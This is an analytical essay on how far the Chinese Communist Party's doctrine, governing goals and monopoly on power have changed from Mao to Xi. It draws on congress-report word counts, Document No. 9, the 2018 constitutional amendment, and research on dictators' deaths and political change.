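National security is the strongest case for saying that the governing goal has changed. Deng said that development was the only hard truth. Since 2014 Xi has promoted an "overall" view of security that covers food, energy, culture, data and much else, and treats threats from inside China as the most pressing. *Five takeaways from the report to 20th CPC National Congress* (2022), by the state broadcaster CGTN, quotes Xi's report to the 2022 congress as calling national security the "bedrock of national rejuvenation". In the same report he told officials to promote it in every area of their work. The party now tells its officials to pursue development and security together.

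Officials have acted on the emphasis on security even when it was expensive, which suggests it is more than a slogan. The campaign against technology companies helped to wipe more than a trillion dollars off their market value, the party kept its strict Covid controls until the end of 2022, and in 2023 police raided consultancies on which foreign investors relied for information. It remains unclear whose security officials are protecting. Chinese leaders have ordinary reasons to worry about imported oil and American export controls, and any government that wanted China to be rich and strong would try to reduce such risks. But the 2022 report also introduced the term "system security", which means the preservation of the regime, so some of what looks like a new goal may be the party's old goal of keeping its monopoly on power.

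### Counting the party's words

Congress reports are useful for measuring such shifts because leaders deliver one every five years in much the same format. Kwon, Kim and Park (2023), in *An Analysis of the 20th National Congress Report through Text-mining Methods*, compared the reports of 2012, 2017 and 2022. They took the Chinese texts from a party website, split them into words with software, corrected the errors by hand and kept the content words, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. Then they counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

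| | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Development", share of content words | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| "National security", times used | 4 | 18 | 17 |
| "National security", share of word pairs | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.33% |

"National security" rose from the 175th most common word pair in 2012 to the most common by 2022. Kwon and colleagues conclude that its weight at least doubled between 2017 and 2022.

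That is probably overstated. Their text of the 2022 report has 6,854 words, compared with 15,232 for the 2017 report, so it seems to be abridged. David Bandurski, who worked from the full texts for China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022), describes the two reports as almost equal in length. He found that Xi used "national security" 60 per cent more often in 2022 than in 2017, which is still a large increase over five years.

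Bandurski warns against counting single words. The Chinese word for "security" also appears in phrases about workplace safety and reliable supply chains, so CGTN's count of 80 mentions in the English version is less significant than it seems. A search for the two characters that mean "democracy" also returns an accidental match, where "people" is next to a word for "main".

The same problem affects "development", the most common word in all three reports. Kwon and colleagues call this certain proof that the party's commitment to development hasn't changed. But the party can keep a word and change what it stands for, and their own counts suggest it did so to some extent. "Economic development" fell from 16 uses in 2012 to four in 2017, while "high-quality development" rose from one use in 2017 to eight in 2022, even though the 2022 text was shortened. They also compared each report with 1.8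 million words of ordinary Chinese writing, and the most distinctive word was "development" in 2012 and "party" in 2017.

Perhaps the most telling change is that the 2022 party congress report did not mention "political reform." The 1987 report had a section on it, and every later leader kept the phrase, though it appeared seven times in 2002 and only once in 2017. The phrase had never promised competitive elections, but it had let officials argue for more public participation and oversight. Dropping it is a clear change in doctrine and makes the party's existing refusal to share power more explicit.

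Xi's changes look smaller over a longer period, because he has not reversed the party's earlier shift from revolutionary ideals and class struggle to economic reform and modernisation. Huang and Tang found that shift in *Development and Governing Philosophy in CPC's Discourse by the Party Congress Reports*, using software that groups words by how often they appear together.

### Continuity or break?

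Miller thinks Xi is Deng's successor, not a Maoist. Unlike Mao, Xi doesn't put class struggle first, trust willpower to overcome poverty or use mass movements to discipline the party. He accepts that economic development is the party's foremost task, that it must respect economic realities and that a tightly disciplined party must lead it. Miller finds the same views in Deng and in the congress of 1956. On her account, the new contradiction of 2017 meant only that the party had finished the task it set in 1978 and could begin the next one. Tighter control is also consistent with her reading, because Lowenthal had predicted that a modernising party would grow anxious about its power and reassert itself in society.

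Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who wrote a doctorate on Xi's ideas, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi has changed the party's values. He thinks Xi sincerely believes in an ideology that Rudd calls Marxist nationalism. In his account, Xi has moved politics to the Leninist left by putting the party above the state and himself above the party. Xi has also moved economic policy to the Marxist left, with more state direction and less trust in private business, and foreign policy to the nationalist right. Rudd takes the 2017 contradiction much more seriously than Vavřík does, because he sees it as the theoretical justification for the shift in economic policy.

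Part of this dispute is about whether to compare Xi with Mao or with Deng. Miller shows that Xi is unlike Mao, but Rudd's argument requires only that Xi stand well to the left of Deng. Miller's list of Deng's principles is also selective. Deng wanted leaders to retire, tried for a time to separate the party from the government, and advised China to keep a low profile abroad. Xi has abandoned all three, so if they belong on the list, he looks much less like Deng's heir.

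The evidence that Xi has moved left on economics is mixed. Rudd is right that the state directs more of the economy. Anthony Saich writes in the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues that Xi favours state-owned companies wherever possible, and that large private ones thrive or suffer as the party chooses. But private firms still provide almost 90 per cent of new urban jobs, and the retreat from common prosperity is hard to reconcile with a Marxist concern for equality. "Left" therefore describes Xi's support for state control much better than his approach to redistribution.

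Miller's view does not easily explain the times when control and growth conflicted. If development were the foremost task, it is hard to see why the party accepted such large losses for security and discipline. She could answer that the leaders thought these measures would protect growth in the long run, and perhaps they did. But "wealth and power" is a very broad goal. If every sacrifice of wealth counts as an investment in power, almost nothing short of renewed class struggle could count as a change.

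A third view fits the record better than either. Jonathan Czin, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argues in *Burying Deng* (2025) that Xi has methodically broken the norms that governed Chinese politics after Mao, but has rebuilt the system "for control rather than revolution or reformation". This is a break in how leaders hold power, and what they use it for may have changed much less. Xi has rewritten much of the party's doctrine and changed its governing goal, putting security beside growth and caring more about what China can make for itself than about how fast it grows. Still, a planner from 1995 would recognise the aim of a rich and strong China, whereas a Red Guard from 1967 would have found Deng's programme of 1992 unthinkable. Xi's programme is therefore weak evidence for titotal's claim that the party's values keep changing massively.

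### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The October 2025 plenum approved a proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Chen and Shi (2026), in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025*, stress that the proposal contained no target for annual growth and concentrated on technological self-reliance and domestic demand. They take the missing target as a sign of reduced confidence. The previous plan had no fixed target for average growth either, so the omission is weak evidence that growth matters less to the leadership than it used to.

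The plan's treatment of consumption is more informative. Gerard DiPippo, an economic analyst quoted in Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum*, says China's leaders believe consumption will follow from "improving the productive side of the economy". A leadership that had turned towards redistribution would presumably give households more money to spend. The delegates of 1956 would have recognised the plan's emphasis on factories and technology.

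A year later, from 26 to 29 October 2026, the Central Committee devoted its fifth plenum to party discipline. It endorsed a new branch of doctrine, Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building, which senior officials had unveiled in June (relayed in Tibetan Review's *Another Xi Jinping thought is made China's official party doctrine* (2026)). The committee's statement, published in Global Times as *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), presents the doctrine as answering what kind of "long-term governing Marxist party" to build. The statement gives two reasons for strict discipline, to consolidate the party's long-term hold on power and to achieve national rejuvenation, but doesn't say which should take priority if they conflict.

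In the accompanying resolution, the party tells officials not to turn the areas they run into "private fiefdoms" and to take important decisions collectively, according to ABC Color's *Xi avisa de "impurezas" en Partido Comunista y anuncia mayor rigor* (2026). But at the top, the party still insists on centralised leadership with Xi at the core. Disciplinary bodies punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. Of the 205 full members elected to the Central Committee in 2022, 168 attended the plenum of October 2025, then the lowest turnout since Mao's death. Only 162 full members attended this one. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has shrunk from seven members to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin.

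These purges don't guarantee that officials do what Xi wants, though they make him look dominant. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that in a speech published in October 2026, he complained that subordinates ignored or misapplied some directives, and that some officials proclaimed their loyalty while going their own way. The plenum also didn't give him every honour that observers had expected. Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) notes that the plenum's statement did not call him the "People's Leader", a title that would have raised his status further.

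### Who comes after Xi?

The next congress will meet in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Almost every specialist expects him to stay. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, argues that Xi effectively abolished the customary term limits when he took a third term in 2022, and sees no serious challenge to him now. A fourth term would last until 2032. The Diplomat's *China's Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025) suggests that he may want to remain until 2035, his target date for achieving "socialist modernisation". He would then be 82, the age at which Mao died.

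At the end of 2026 Xi still had no visible heir. Observers most often mention Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier and the youngest member of the Standing Committee, but nobody has found firm evidence that Xi has chosen him. In *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (2025), Czin expects the important question in 2027 to be whether Xi names a successor, and predicts increasingly turbulent politics inside the party but fairly steady policy.

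Xi has good reason to delay naming an heir. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Infobae's news agency that doing so would give power to a subordinate whose decisions he could not fully control or predict. Xi has also said, according to Deccan Herald's *China Leadership*, that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake when it picked Mikhail Gorbachev, the reformer under whom it collapsed. A leader who believes this will want a successor who shares his values, but he has to judge candidates' values from their behaviour, and ambitious candidates know that he is watching.

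The party is already choosing the 2,360 delegates to the congress and is due to finish by the end of June 2027. It will reject any candidate it considers politically unfit, whatever their other merits, according to the Korean report *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화* from Head Topics.

A younger generation is moving up beneath the top level. In *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen writes that officials born between 1964 and 1969 increasingly run the provincial party committees, while people born in the 1970s are becoming governors. The oldest of them were children when Mao died, and some of those born in the late 1960s were university students during the 1989 protests. Xi seems to have noticed the difference. In remarks published on 1 November 2026 explaining the new discipline resolution, he said that the growing number of officials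 born after the economic reforms began would require new kinds of training and management.

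## What has stayed the same under every leader?

The younger officials whom Xi wants to train differently have joined a party whose basic rules are older than the People's Republic. In an essay for the collection edited by Chiu and colleagues, Anthony Saich lists what he thinks the party has kept since the 1920s. These features include its Leninist organisation, its claim to know the people's interests and to interpret history for them, its control over society, its preference for the collective over the individual, and its hope of making China rich, powerful and territorially united.

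Saich also lists adaptability among the things that never change. He traces it to the years before 1949, when the party survived by adjusting to local conditions. Peng Zhen, who ran one of its rural bases, thought state-owned factories were hopeless there and said of small and medium businesses, "if it gives milk, it is mother." Dropping methods that don't work is one of the party's oldest habits, so a new economic policy doesn't necessarily mean that its leaders' values have changed.

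### The organisation and the Cultural Revolution

A Leninist party, modelled on the one Lenin built in Russia, is a disciplined minority that claims to lead everyone else. Its main rule is "democratic centralism". Members may argue before a decision, but afterwards everyone must carry it out. The minority submits to the majority, each level obeys the one above it, and the whole party obeys the Central Committee. Higher levels also choose the leaders of lower ones, so centralism usually outweighs democracy. The party bans organised factions, so members who lose an argument can't campaign to reopen it.

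Much of this machinery has outlasted its original purposes. Daniel Koss writes in the same collection that the party imported the Leninist cell, its smallest unit, to start a revolution, and now uses cells to influence state and private companies. The political scientist Minxin Pei said in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), that after Mao died the party kept its institutions but used them differently, and gave up mass terror. Xi could therefore revive the old style of rule without building new institutions.

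The party's monopoly on power survived even the Cultural Revolution, although its organisation did not stay intact. Mao urged people to overthrow party committees, and for about two years much of the apparatus barely functioned. He wanted to bring down the officials who ran the party, but he would not let another organisation replace it. In February 1967 the central leadership banned all nationwide mass organisations, which might have grown into rivals. In the same month radicals in Shanghai proclaimed a commune, and Mao objected that it left no place for the party. He told them there had to be a party, whatever they called it. They renamed the commune a "revolutionary committee", and by 1971 the party had rebuilt its own committees in every province.

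### The Four Cardinal Principles

In the winter of 1978 people in Beijing began putting up posters on what became known as Democracy Wall. Some attacked Mao, and a few asked for democracy. Deng tolerated them for several months. Then, on 30 March 1979, he told a party forum on theory that modernisation required everyone to uphold four principles. China had to stay socialist, keep the dictatorship of the proletariat, accept the Communist Party's leadership and continue to follow Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

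In *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, Deng (1979) identified some of the people he had in mind: a Beijing group that had asked the American president to "show concern" for human rights in China, a Shanghai group that had called proletarian dictatorship "the source of all evils", and petitioners who had occupied offices and gone on hunger strike. Police had arrested Wei Jingsheng, the best known of the poster writers, the day before the speech, and a court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. According to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the 1989 protests, the forum ended abruptly a few days after Deng spoke, and the authorities shut down the democracy walls by force.

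Deng defended party rule on practical grounds. He asked who would organise the economy, the armed forces and modernisation without the party. He admitted that its leadership was "not infallible" but said it had always corrected its errors through its own organisation. Radicals had tried to push the party committees aside during the Cultural Revolution, and he thought the results were clear to everyone.

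Deng said in 1979 that the principles were not new, but only one of them, the leadership of the party, has kept its meaning since. He described a socialist economy as one "based on public ownership" and promised never to import the capitalist system, but private firms now produce most of China's output. He did not believe a bourgeoisie could re-emerge under socialism, yet the party later invited business owners to join while the constitution still described the state as essentially a dictatorship of the proletariat. Deng himself had already made Mao Zedong Thought flexible by excluding Mao's mistakes from it.

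### Political reform from 1986 to 1989

Deng himself called for political reform in 1986, because he thought the party's interference in government was holding back the economy. Zhao Ziyang, then the premier, led a group that drafted proposals to separate the party from the government. That December students demonstrated for democracy, and in January party elders forced out Hu Yaobang, the liberal general secretary. Deng's talks that winter, in *Deng Xiaoping Selected Works*, include one titled "Take a clear-cut stand against bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western political ideas, and another whose title calls for more education in the Four Cardinal Principles. But Zhao succeeded Hu, and the proposals survived.

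Pei thinks China came closest to political liberalisation in 1987, though in retrospect he puts the chance at less than half. He says Deng approved the blueprint but the Central Committee did not. The claim about the committee seems too strong, since it endorsed the blueprint in principle that October and Zhao put the main points into his report to the party congress. The party then began to remove its controlling groups from government ministries, but restored them after the army crushed the protests of 1989. Zhao, who had opposed martial law, spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

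Even if the plan had succeeded, the party would have kept its monopoly on power. Zhao's report ruled out a system of parties taking turns in office. Pei expected the reforms to make China "less totalitarian and more authoritarian". He says Deng and his conservative rival Chen Yun both wanted "one party rule forever" and fought over which economic policy would secure it.

Zhao is still evidence against the view that the party's leaders must all value its monopoly on power. In recordings he made secretly under house arrest, he concluded that parliamentary democracy was the best system available. He came to believe this after rising to general secretary, but he recorded it only after he had lost the power to act on it.

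### Document No. 9

The demand for limits on the party's power returned soon after Xi became general secretary. In January 2013 journalists at *Southern Weekend*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, protested after a propaganda official rewrote an editorial that had praised constitutionalism, the idea that a supreme law should bind the party as well as the state. Other campaigners wanted officials to disclose their wealth. A press report reposted by TRANSCEND, a peace-studies network, links both campaigns to a directive the party's General Office sent to officials on 22 April. Outsiders call it Document No. 9. In 2015 a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu, then 71, to seven years in prison for leaking it, though a higher court later reduced the term.

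The text appears in English in ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013). In it the party warned officials against seven "false ideological trends":

- Western constitutional democracy;
- "universal values";
- civil society, meaning citizens' groups outside the party's control;
- neoliberalism, including full privatisation;
- Western ideas of journalism;
- "historical nihilism", meaning accounts that discredit the party's past;
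- doubts about market reform or about whether China's system is still socialist.

The party's stated objections to five of these concerned its own leadership, including its control of the media and its right to go on ruling. The exceptions are neoliberalism and doubts about reform. The party condemned both people who said reform had gone too far and people who said it had not gone far enough. It also objected to anyone using either the decades before 1978 or those after to discredit the other. By 2013 the party was protecting its record of changing course as well as its monopoly on power.

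ChinaFile's editors could not tell at the time whether the directive expressed the view of one faction or of the whole leadership, although it claimed the central leadership's approval. By 2023, when ChinaFile published *Document 9 10 Years Later*, it looked like an announcement of how Xi would govern. Much of the directive would have fitted into Deng's 1979 speech, including the suspicion that domestic critics were working with foreigners. But Deng had mostly attacked particular groups, while the new leadership told officials to deny whole bodies of thought any outlet.

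### The 2018 clause

In March 2018, the legislature removed the president's term limit and, in the same vote, added a sentence to Article 1 of the state constitution. The new sentence calls the party's leadership "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics", a phrase Xi had used in a 2014 speech. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) describes this as the first mention of the party in the body of the constitution, outside the preamble.

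That is true only of the constitution adopted in 1982. *China's New "Xi Jinping Constitution"* (2018), an essay on the Japanese website Nippon.com, says that the constitutions of 1975 and 1978 put the party's leadership in the main body too. The drafters of 1982 took it out because they thought that a legal duty to support the party, right or wrong, amounted to using the party to rule the state. Xinhua's *CPC leadership stressed in constitutional amendment* (2018) quotes an official as saying that the constitution had always been "very clear and consistent" on the subject, which leaves out the two changes to the legal text since the Cultural Revolution.

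The 2018 constitutional clause on party leadership hardly changed the party's actual power. Lin (2019) argues in *The 2018 Constitutional Amendments* that the clause makes no practical difference, because the party has insisted on its leadership since 1949 and most Chinese constitutional scholars already regarded the preamble as binding. NPC Observer notes that if those scholars are wrong about the preamble, the clause makes competitive multi-party politics unconstitutional for the first time. But the authorities were already acting without that legal basis. On 18 January 2018, the lawyer Yu Wensheng published an open letter that asked for, among other things, presidential elections with more than one candidate. The authorities detained him early the next morning, seven weeks before the clause was adopted.

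The Nippon.com essay also claims that the new wording makes one-party rule an end in itself rather than a means to a distant goal. In 1979, by contrast, Deng defended the party by pointing to what it could deliver. Still, lawyers drafting a constitution have many reasons to choose a phrase, so the wording is weak evidence of what Xi would do if party rule and national strength ever conflicted.

### Speaking for the people and the past

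Saich compares the party to a trustee that decides what is good for people without asking them. The party has claimed to represent people even when it had little contact with them. It lost its base among urban workers in 1927 and did not rebuild it until 1949, but it called itself the party of the proletariat throughout. Peasants gave the party most of its support in those years. They received land after the revolution but soon lost it to the collectives. A former party secretary of Tibet said the party was like a parent to Tibetans and "always considerate about what the children need".

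On the same basis, the party claims the right to decide what happened in the past, as it has done in its three historical resolutions. Saich goes further, saying that the party considers itself infallible and blames serious mistakes on individuals or foreigners. But he makes exceptions for the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, disasters that took up about half of Mao's time in power, and Deng's 1979 admission doesn't fit his claim either. The narrower claim that only the party may decide which errors to admit does hold under every leader.

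The party has been less consistent in putting the collective before the individual. Deng told the forum in 1979 that the party should not ignore personal interests, but that they must give way to collective ones. The next year the leadership asked couples to have only one child, and officials enforced the limit with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. Since 2016 the party has allowed and then encouraged larger families because it worries about having too few workers, but it still treats births as a matter of national need.

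In most of economic life, by contrast, people now choose their own jobs, homes and purchases, which few could do under Mao. Saich thinks this freedom makes the party uneasy about markets, and that it has built new structures, including its own "non-governmental" organisations, to bind people to it as the old collectives dissolved. It has also limited how long children may play video games, but these controls are much looser than the commune was. The party has been consistent mainly in refusing to let individuals organise politically.

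### Territory, wealth and power

The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1982) calls Taiwan "sacred territory" and reunification the duty of all Chinese people, and the amended version of 2018 keeps the passage. The party was less attached to the idea before it governed the country. In 1931 the small state it ran in southern China promised minorities the right to secede, and in 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he would help Taiwan win independence from Japan.

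Since 1949 no leader has accepted the separation of Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, but the party has been flexible elsewhere. In the early 1960s it gave up some of the land it claimed to settle its borders with neighbours such as Burma and Nepal. After Britain returned Hong Kong in 1997, the party let opposition parties sit in the city's legislature, under rules that kept them from choosing the government. This was the largest exception to the party's monopoly on power since 1949. It ended in 2021, when Beijing restricted elections to candidates it considered patriots.

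All five leaders have wanted national wealth and power, but this is a constant only in a loose sense, because they have disagreed about what was worth giving up for it. Saich says the party's founders turned to Marxism to rescue China from the chaos of the warlord years, and that they would applaud Xi's talk of national rejuvenation. Mao also wanted a strong China, but he repeatedly put class struggle first, and Deng complained that the radicals' version of socialism amounted to "universal poverty".

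### Do the leaders believe their doctrine?

Some observers think party leaders use doctrine to justify decisions they have already made for other reasons. If so, a new doctrine serves the same goal as the old one. The reform era supports this view, since the party usually found a socialist name for a practice after people had adopted it. In 1979 Deng said that China would be adhering to Marxism "precisely by succeeding in the four modernizations". By that standard, almost anything that made the country modern could count as Marxist. According to Pei, the leadership agreed after the Soviet Union fell that only capitalism could save the Communist Party.

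In 2018, workers at Jasic, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to form a union, and students from leading universities, many of them committed Marxists, went to help. Police detained about fifty of the activists in a single raid. Leaders who took Marx as a guide to the interests of workers should have hesitated to do this, so the raid suggests that China's leaders cared more about protecting their monopoly on power.

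Others think the leaders mean what they say, because they have given up so much for it. At Lushan in 1959 Mao defended the Great Leap while peasants starved. His quarrel with the Soviet leaders, whom he accused of betraying the revolution, contributed to China losing its only powerful ally and Soviet help with nuclear weapons. By 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on the border. Xi has accepted heavy economic losses for the sake of discipline and security, and Kevin Rudd takes this as a sign of conviction. Document No. 9 is also some evidence of sincerity, because it was an internal directive. If Marxist language were only for show, officials would have less need of it when writing to each other, though officials also learn from such directives what to say in public.

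Giving up growth doesn't prove that a leader believes in the doctrine, because a leader who cared only about control would give up growth to keep it. Following the doctrine even when it endangered the party's hold on power would be better evidence. Mao did this in the Cultural Revolution. No leader since 1978 has done anything comparable, and when Marxist principle and party control have conflicted, as they did at Jasic, leaders have chosen control. The evidence of belief is therefore strong for Mao and much weaker for his successors.

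A leader could also believe the one part of the doctrine that suits him. Deng may well have believed that China would fall apart without the party. People in power easily persuade themselves that the country needs them, and that belief would lead to the same arrests as cynicism. Even a cynic has to use the party's official language. Alice Miller, drawing on the political scientist Leslie Holmes, notes that ideology gives a regime shared concepts and vocabulary as well as a justification. An official who wants lower taxes on business can argue for them in the party's terms, but one who wants competitive elections can't argue for them without attacking the party's leadership.

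### Five leaders compared

| Leader | Doctrine | Governing goal | Party monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | Mao Zedong Thought; class struggle as the main problem for most of the period after 1957 | An equal society through class struggle, alongside rapid industrialisation | Kept, even while he attacked the party's own committees |
| Deng | Socialism with Chinese characteristics; backward production as the main problem | Economic modernisation | Kept; he set out the Four Cardinal Principles and crushed the 1989 protests |
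| Jiang | Socialist market economy; Three Represents | Faster growth, with stress on science and technology | Kept; business owners could join the party, but founders of a rival one went to prison |
| Hu | Scientific Outlook on Development | Growth with less social and environmental damage | Kept; the writer Liu Xiaobo went to prison over a petition for multi-party democracy |
| Xi | Xi Jinping Thought; unbalanced development as the main problem | National strength, with security beside growth | Kept, and written into Article 1 of the constitution |

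The party's monopoly on power has barely changed. Leaders have changed who may join the party, how closely it supervises the government and how openly the law states its supremacy, but none has let another organisation compete with it for national power. Doctrine and the governing goal have both changed a great deal, and by far the largest change in each came between Mao and Deng. In the 1960s, Mao's followers persecuted people for views much milder than the ones Jiang wrote into the party constitution.

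## What caused the changes, and did they need a leader to die?

Mao died in September 1976, and 27 months later the party stopped putting class struggle first. Nobody had managed to make that change last while he was alive, so perhaps the party changes its goals mainly when its leaders die. If so, a party whose leaders never died would keep the same goal forever. But other events could also explain the change. By 1978 China had been through a famine and a decade of political violence. Officials whom Mao had purged were back in office, and some of them had just seen how much richer other countries were.

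### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan made the case that succession caused the changes in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). By "totalitarian" he means a government that tries to remake human nature, which takes more terror than staying in power does. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China became much less brutal without such a defeat, soon after their harshest leaders died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, freed most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

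Caplan thinks these systems changed because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for the old policies, even though those policies could have continued. He doesn't think poor performance explains the change, because the systems were "most stable when their performance was worst". Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and conditions were comparatively good by the time the reforms began. He thinks the old guard could have done much more to prevent the change. In 1985 the Soviet Politburo could have considered only hardliners, instead of choosing the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

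Caplan admits he has very few cases, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that they effectively count as one. Khrushchev kept the planned economy and the basic structure of Stalin's state, so Stalin's death changed the government's methods much more than its aims. China after Mao is the clearest example of a change in aims, so much of the theory depends on it.

It is also not obvious why a dictator's successor should be milder. A reader of Caplan's blog suggested in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that ruthless leaders get rid of anyone nearly as ruthless. North Korea might be an exception because its ruling family could choose equally brutal heirs, though another reader doubted that families are good at this. The explanation doesn't fit China very well. Mao's most radical allies outlived him and lost only because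 his other colleagues arrested them, and Deng later sent the army against unarmed protesters.

### Four extra years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses Caplan's argument alongside an estimate by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four years longer. By that estimate, death seems to be a minor cause of political change.

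Sandberg used a database of political leaders to model how a ruler's risk of losing power changes with age and time in office. In his account, the risk starts high, falls as the ruler eliminates his rivals and slowly rises again. Most dictators lose power to the people around them before old age becomes a problem. The average dictator ruled for about 12 years, and when Sandberg removed the effect of ageing from the model, the average rose to about 16. If the risk were the same every year, it would fall from one in 12 to one in 16 without ageing, so ageing would account for a quarter of departures. Sandberg had not published the full analysis when Finnveden and his co-authors cited it, so the 16-year estimate is provisional.

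The two men do disagree about particular cases. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed them both, Sandberg disagrees with Caplan's estimate of an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still rule Russia if he had succeeded in making himself immortal. Even if Sandberg is right about the average dictator, Caplan could still be right about Mao.

Suppose ageing ends the rule of only ten in every hundred dictators, and each of those ten would otherwise have ruled for another forty years. Curing ageing would then add four years to the average dictator's rule. Most dictators are never secure enough for their health to make much difference to how long they rule, but Mao, who ruled for 27 years, was. The average also doesn't measure how much a country changes when a very secure ruler dies.

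The figures for long-serving rulers support this explanation. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats, other than monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who lasted at least twenty years, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31 per cent, while coups removed only 10 per cent. Among long-serving rulers aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. They had earlier studied deaths in office from 1946 to 2012, and reported in Good Authority that autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways.

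Old age may also matter more than it used to. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*.

### What changes when a dictator dies

A regime usually survives when its dictator dies in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a Michigan State University summary of Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's research, covers 79 such deaths. In 87 per cent of these cases the regime was intact through the following year, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left through coups, civil wars or other means. The researchers attribute this to the loyalty of the ruler's followers, which a ruler who dies in office has kept to the end. They argue that these followers have good reason to agree on a successor quickly because they want to protect their privileges.

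This is weaker evidence against Caplan than it looks, because it measures whether the regime survived, not what it did with its power. By that measure, China was stable in 1976, since the party kept its monopoly through Mao's death. But the party then gave up the goal he had devoted his last decade to.

Economic growth is a somewhat better sign of whether a new leader governs differently. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2004) compared growth before and after leaders died in office, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. It found that leaders affect growth, especially in autocracies, and that growth tended to improve after an autocrat died. According to *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008), the published study covered 57 natural and accidental deaths, and a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality goes with a difference of 1.5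 percentage points in annual growth.

China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards, in the data Jones uses, though he warns that a single case could be a coincidence. Leaders' deaths affected growth most in autocracies without parties or legislatures. China had a very strong party, which might have made Mao's death matter less, but by 1966 he could turn the public against the party's own officials, and it no longer restrained him much.

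### Two attempts while Mao was alive

The comparison across countries can't show whether China would have changed its goal with Mao still in charge. Two episodes from his lifetime are better evidence, because people tried parts of the later programme and he stopped them.

*Three Freedoms and One Guarantee* describes how Zeng Xisheng, the party secretary of Anhui province, introduced "responsibility fields" there in 1961, after the famine, with Mao's support. The policy made peasants responsible for the output of particular plots. A survey of 36 counties that year found that average yields had risen by 38.9 per cent. Some of that increase must have been ordinary recovery from the famine, but it should still have impressed a leadership short of food.

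In December 1961 Mao suggested that production was recovering and that Anhui no longer needed the method. Early the next year the party removed Zeng, who had also made enemies by zealously promoting the Great Leap, and the province returned to collective farming. When a drought struck in 1978, Anhui tried similar methods again, and this time they lasted. One Chinese account of the later reform, published in English in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Mao's Legacy in Anhui* (1989), treats the people who introduced the fields of 1961 as the reform's pioneers.

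The other attempt came in 1975, when Mao let Deng run the government's daily work. Deng restored order on the railways, pressed steelworks to meet their targets and had his staff draft plans that put production and technical skill first. Mao backed him for most of the year. That November, Mao wanted him to lead the drafting of a resolution calling the Cultural Revolution mostly a success. Deng declined, Mao turned against him, and in April 1976 the party removed him from all his posts.

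In both episodes Mao tolerated a practical policy for a while, then withdrew his support when it threatened what he cared about most. Two and a half years after Deng's fall, Deng had many of the same allies and much the same programme, but now he was winning the argument. The radicals were also in prison by then, but they had been imprisoned only after Mao died. This is much better evidence for Caplan's view of China than the mere fact that reform followed Mao's death.

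### Failure, and the people who remembered it

Caplan shows only that failure didn't threaten the party's hold on power. Failure could still persuade leaders that they were governing badly, so the famine and the Cultural Revolution may have contributed to the change, contrary to what his view implies.

The tens of millions of deaths in the Great Leap changed the party's policy for a time, but not the priorities of Mao, who could overrule everyone else. The encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* reports that at a conference of seven thousand officials in 1962, Mao left daily leadership to Liu Shaoqi and Deng, accepted responsibility for mistakes and endorsed a period of economic "readjustment". But he turned back to class struggle later that year.

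The memory of the famine lasted longer. Provinces that had suffered most tended to move to household farming sooner after Mao died, and Anhui, one of the worst affected, was among the first. The Cultural Revolution had a similar effect on officials, who learned that endless class struggle could destroy their own careers and families.

Many of those officials returned to power between 1977 and the early 1980s. Hu Yaobang took over the party's personnel department in December 1977 and sped up the review of old cases, and by 1982 the party had cleared about three million officials. They had experience of running provinces and ministries, personal reasons to reject class struggle, and a programme that some of them had supported since 1956. Few revolutionary parties have had such a large group of purged leaders able to return, and in the Soviet Union Stalin had executed most of the people who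 could have formed one.

Deng's return may have mattered less than it seems. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, also wanted rapid industrial growth and was eager to import foreign factories. The historians Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue that Hua and Deng disagreed little about the economy. So the party might well have turned towards modernisation under Hua, though he was more attached to collective farming and had less standing to overturn Mao's verdicts.

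### Richer neighbours and the Soviet collapse

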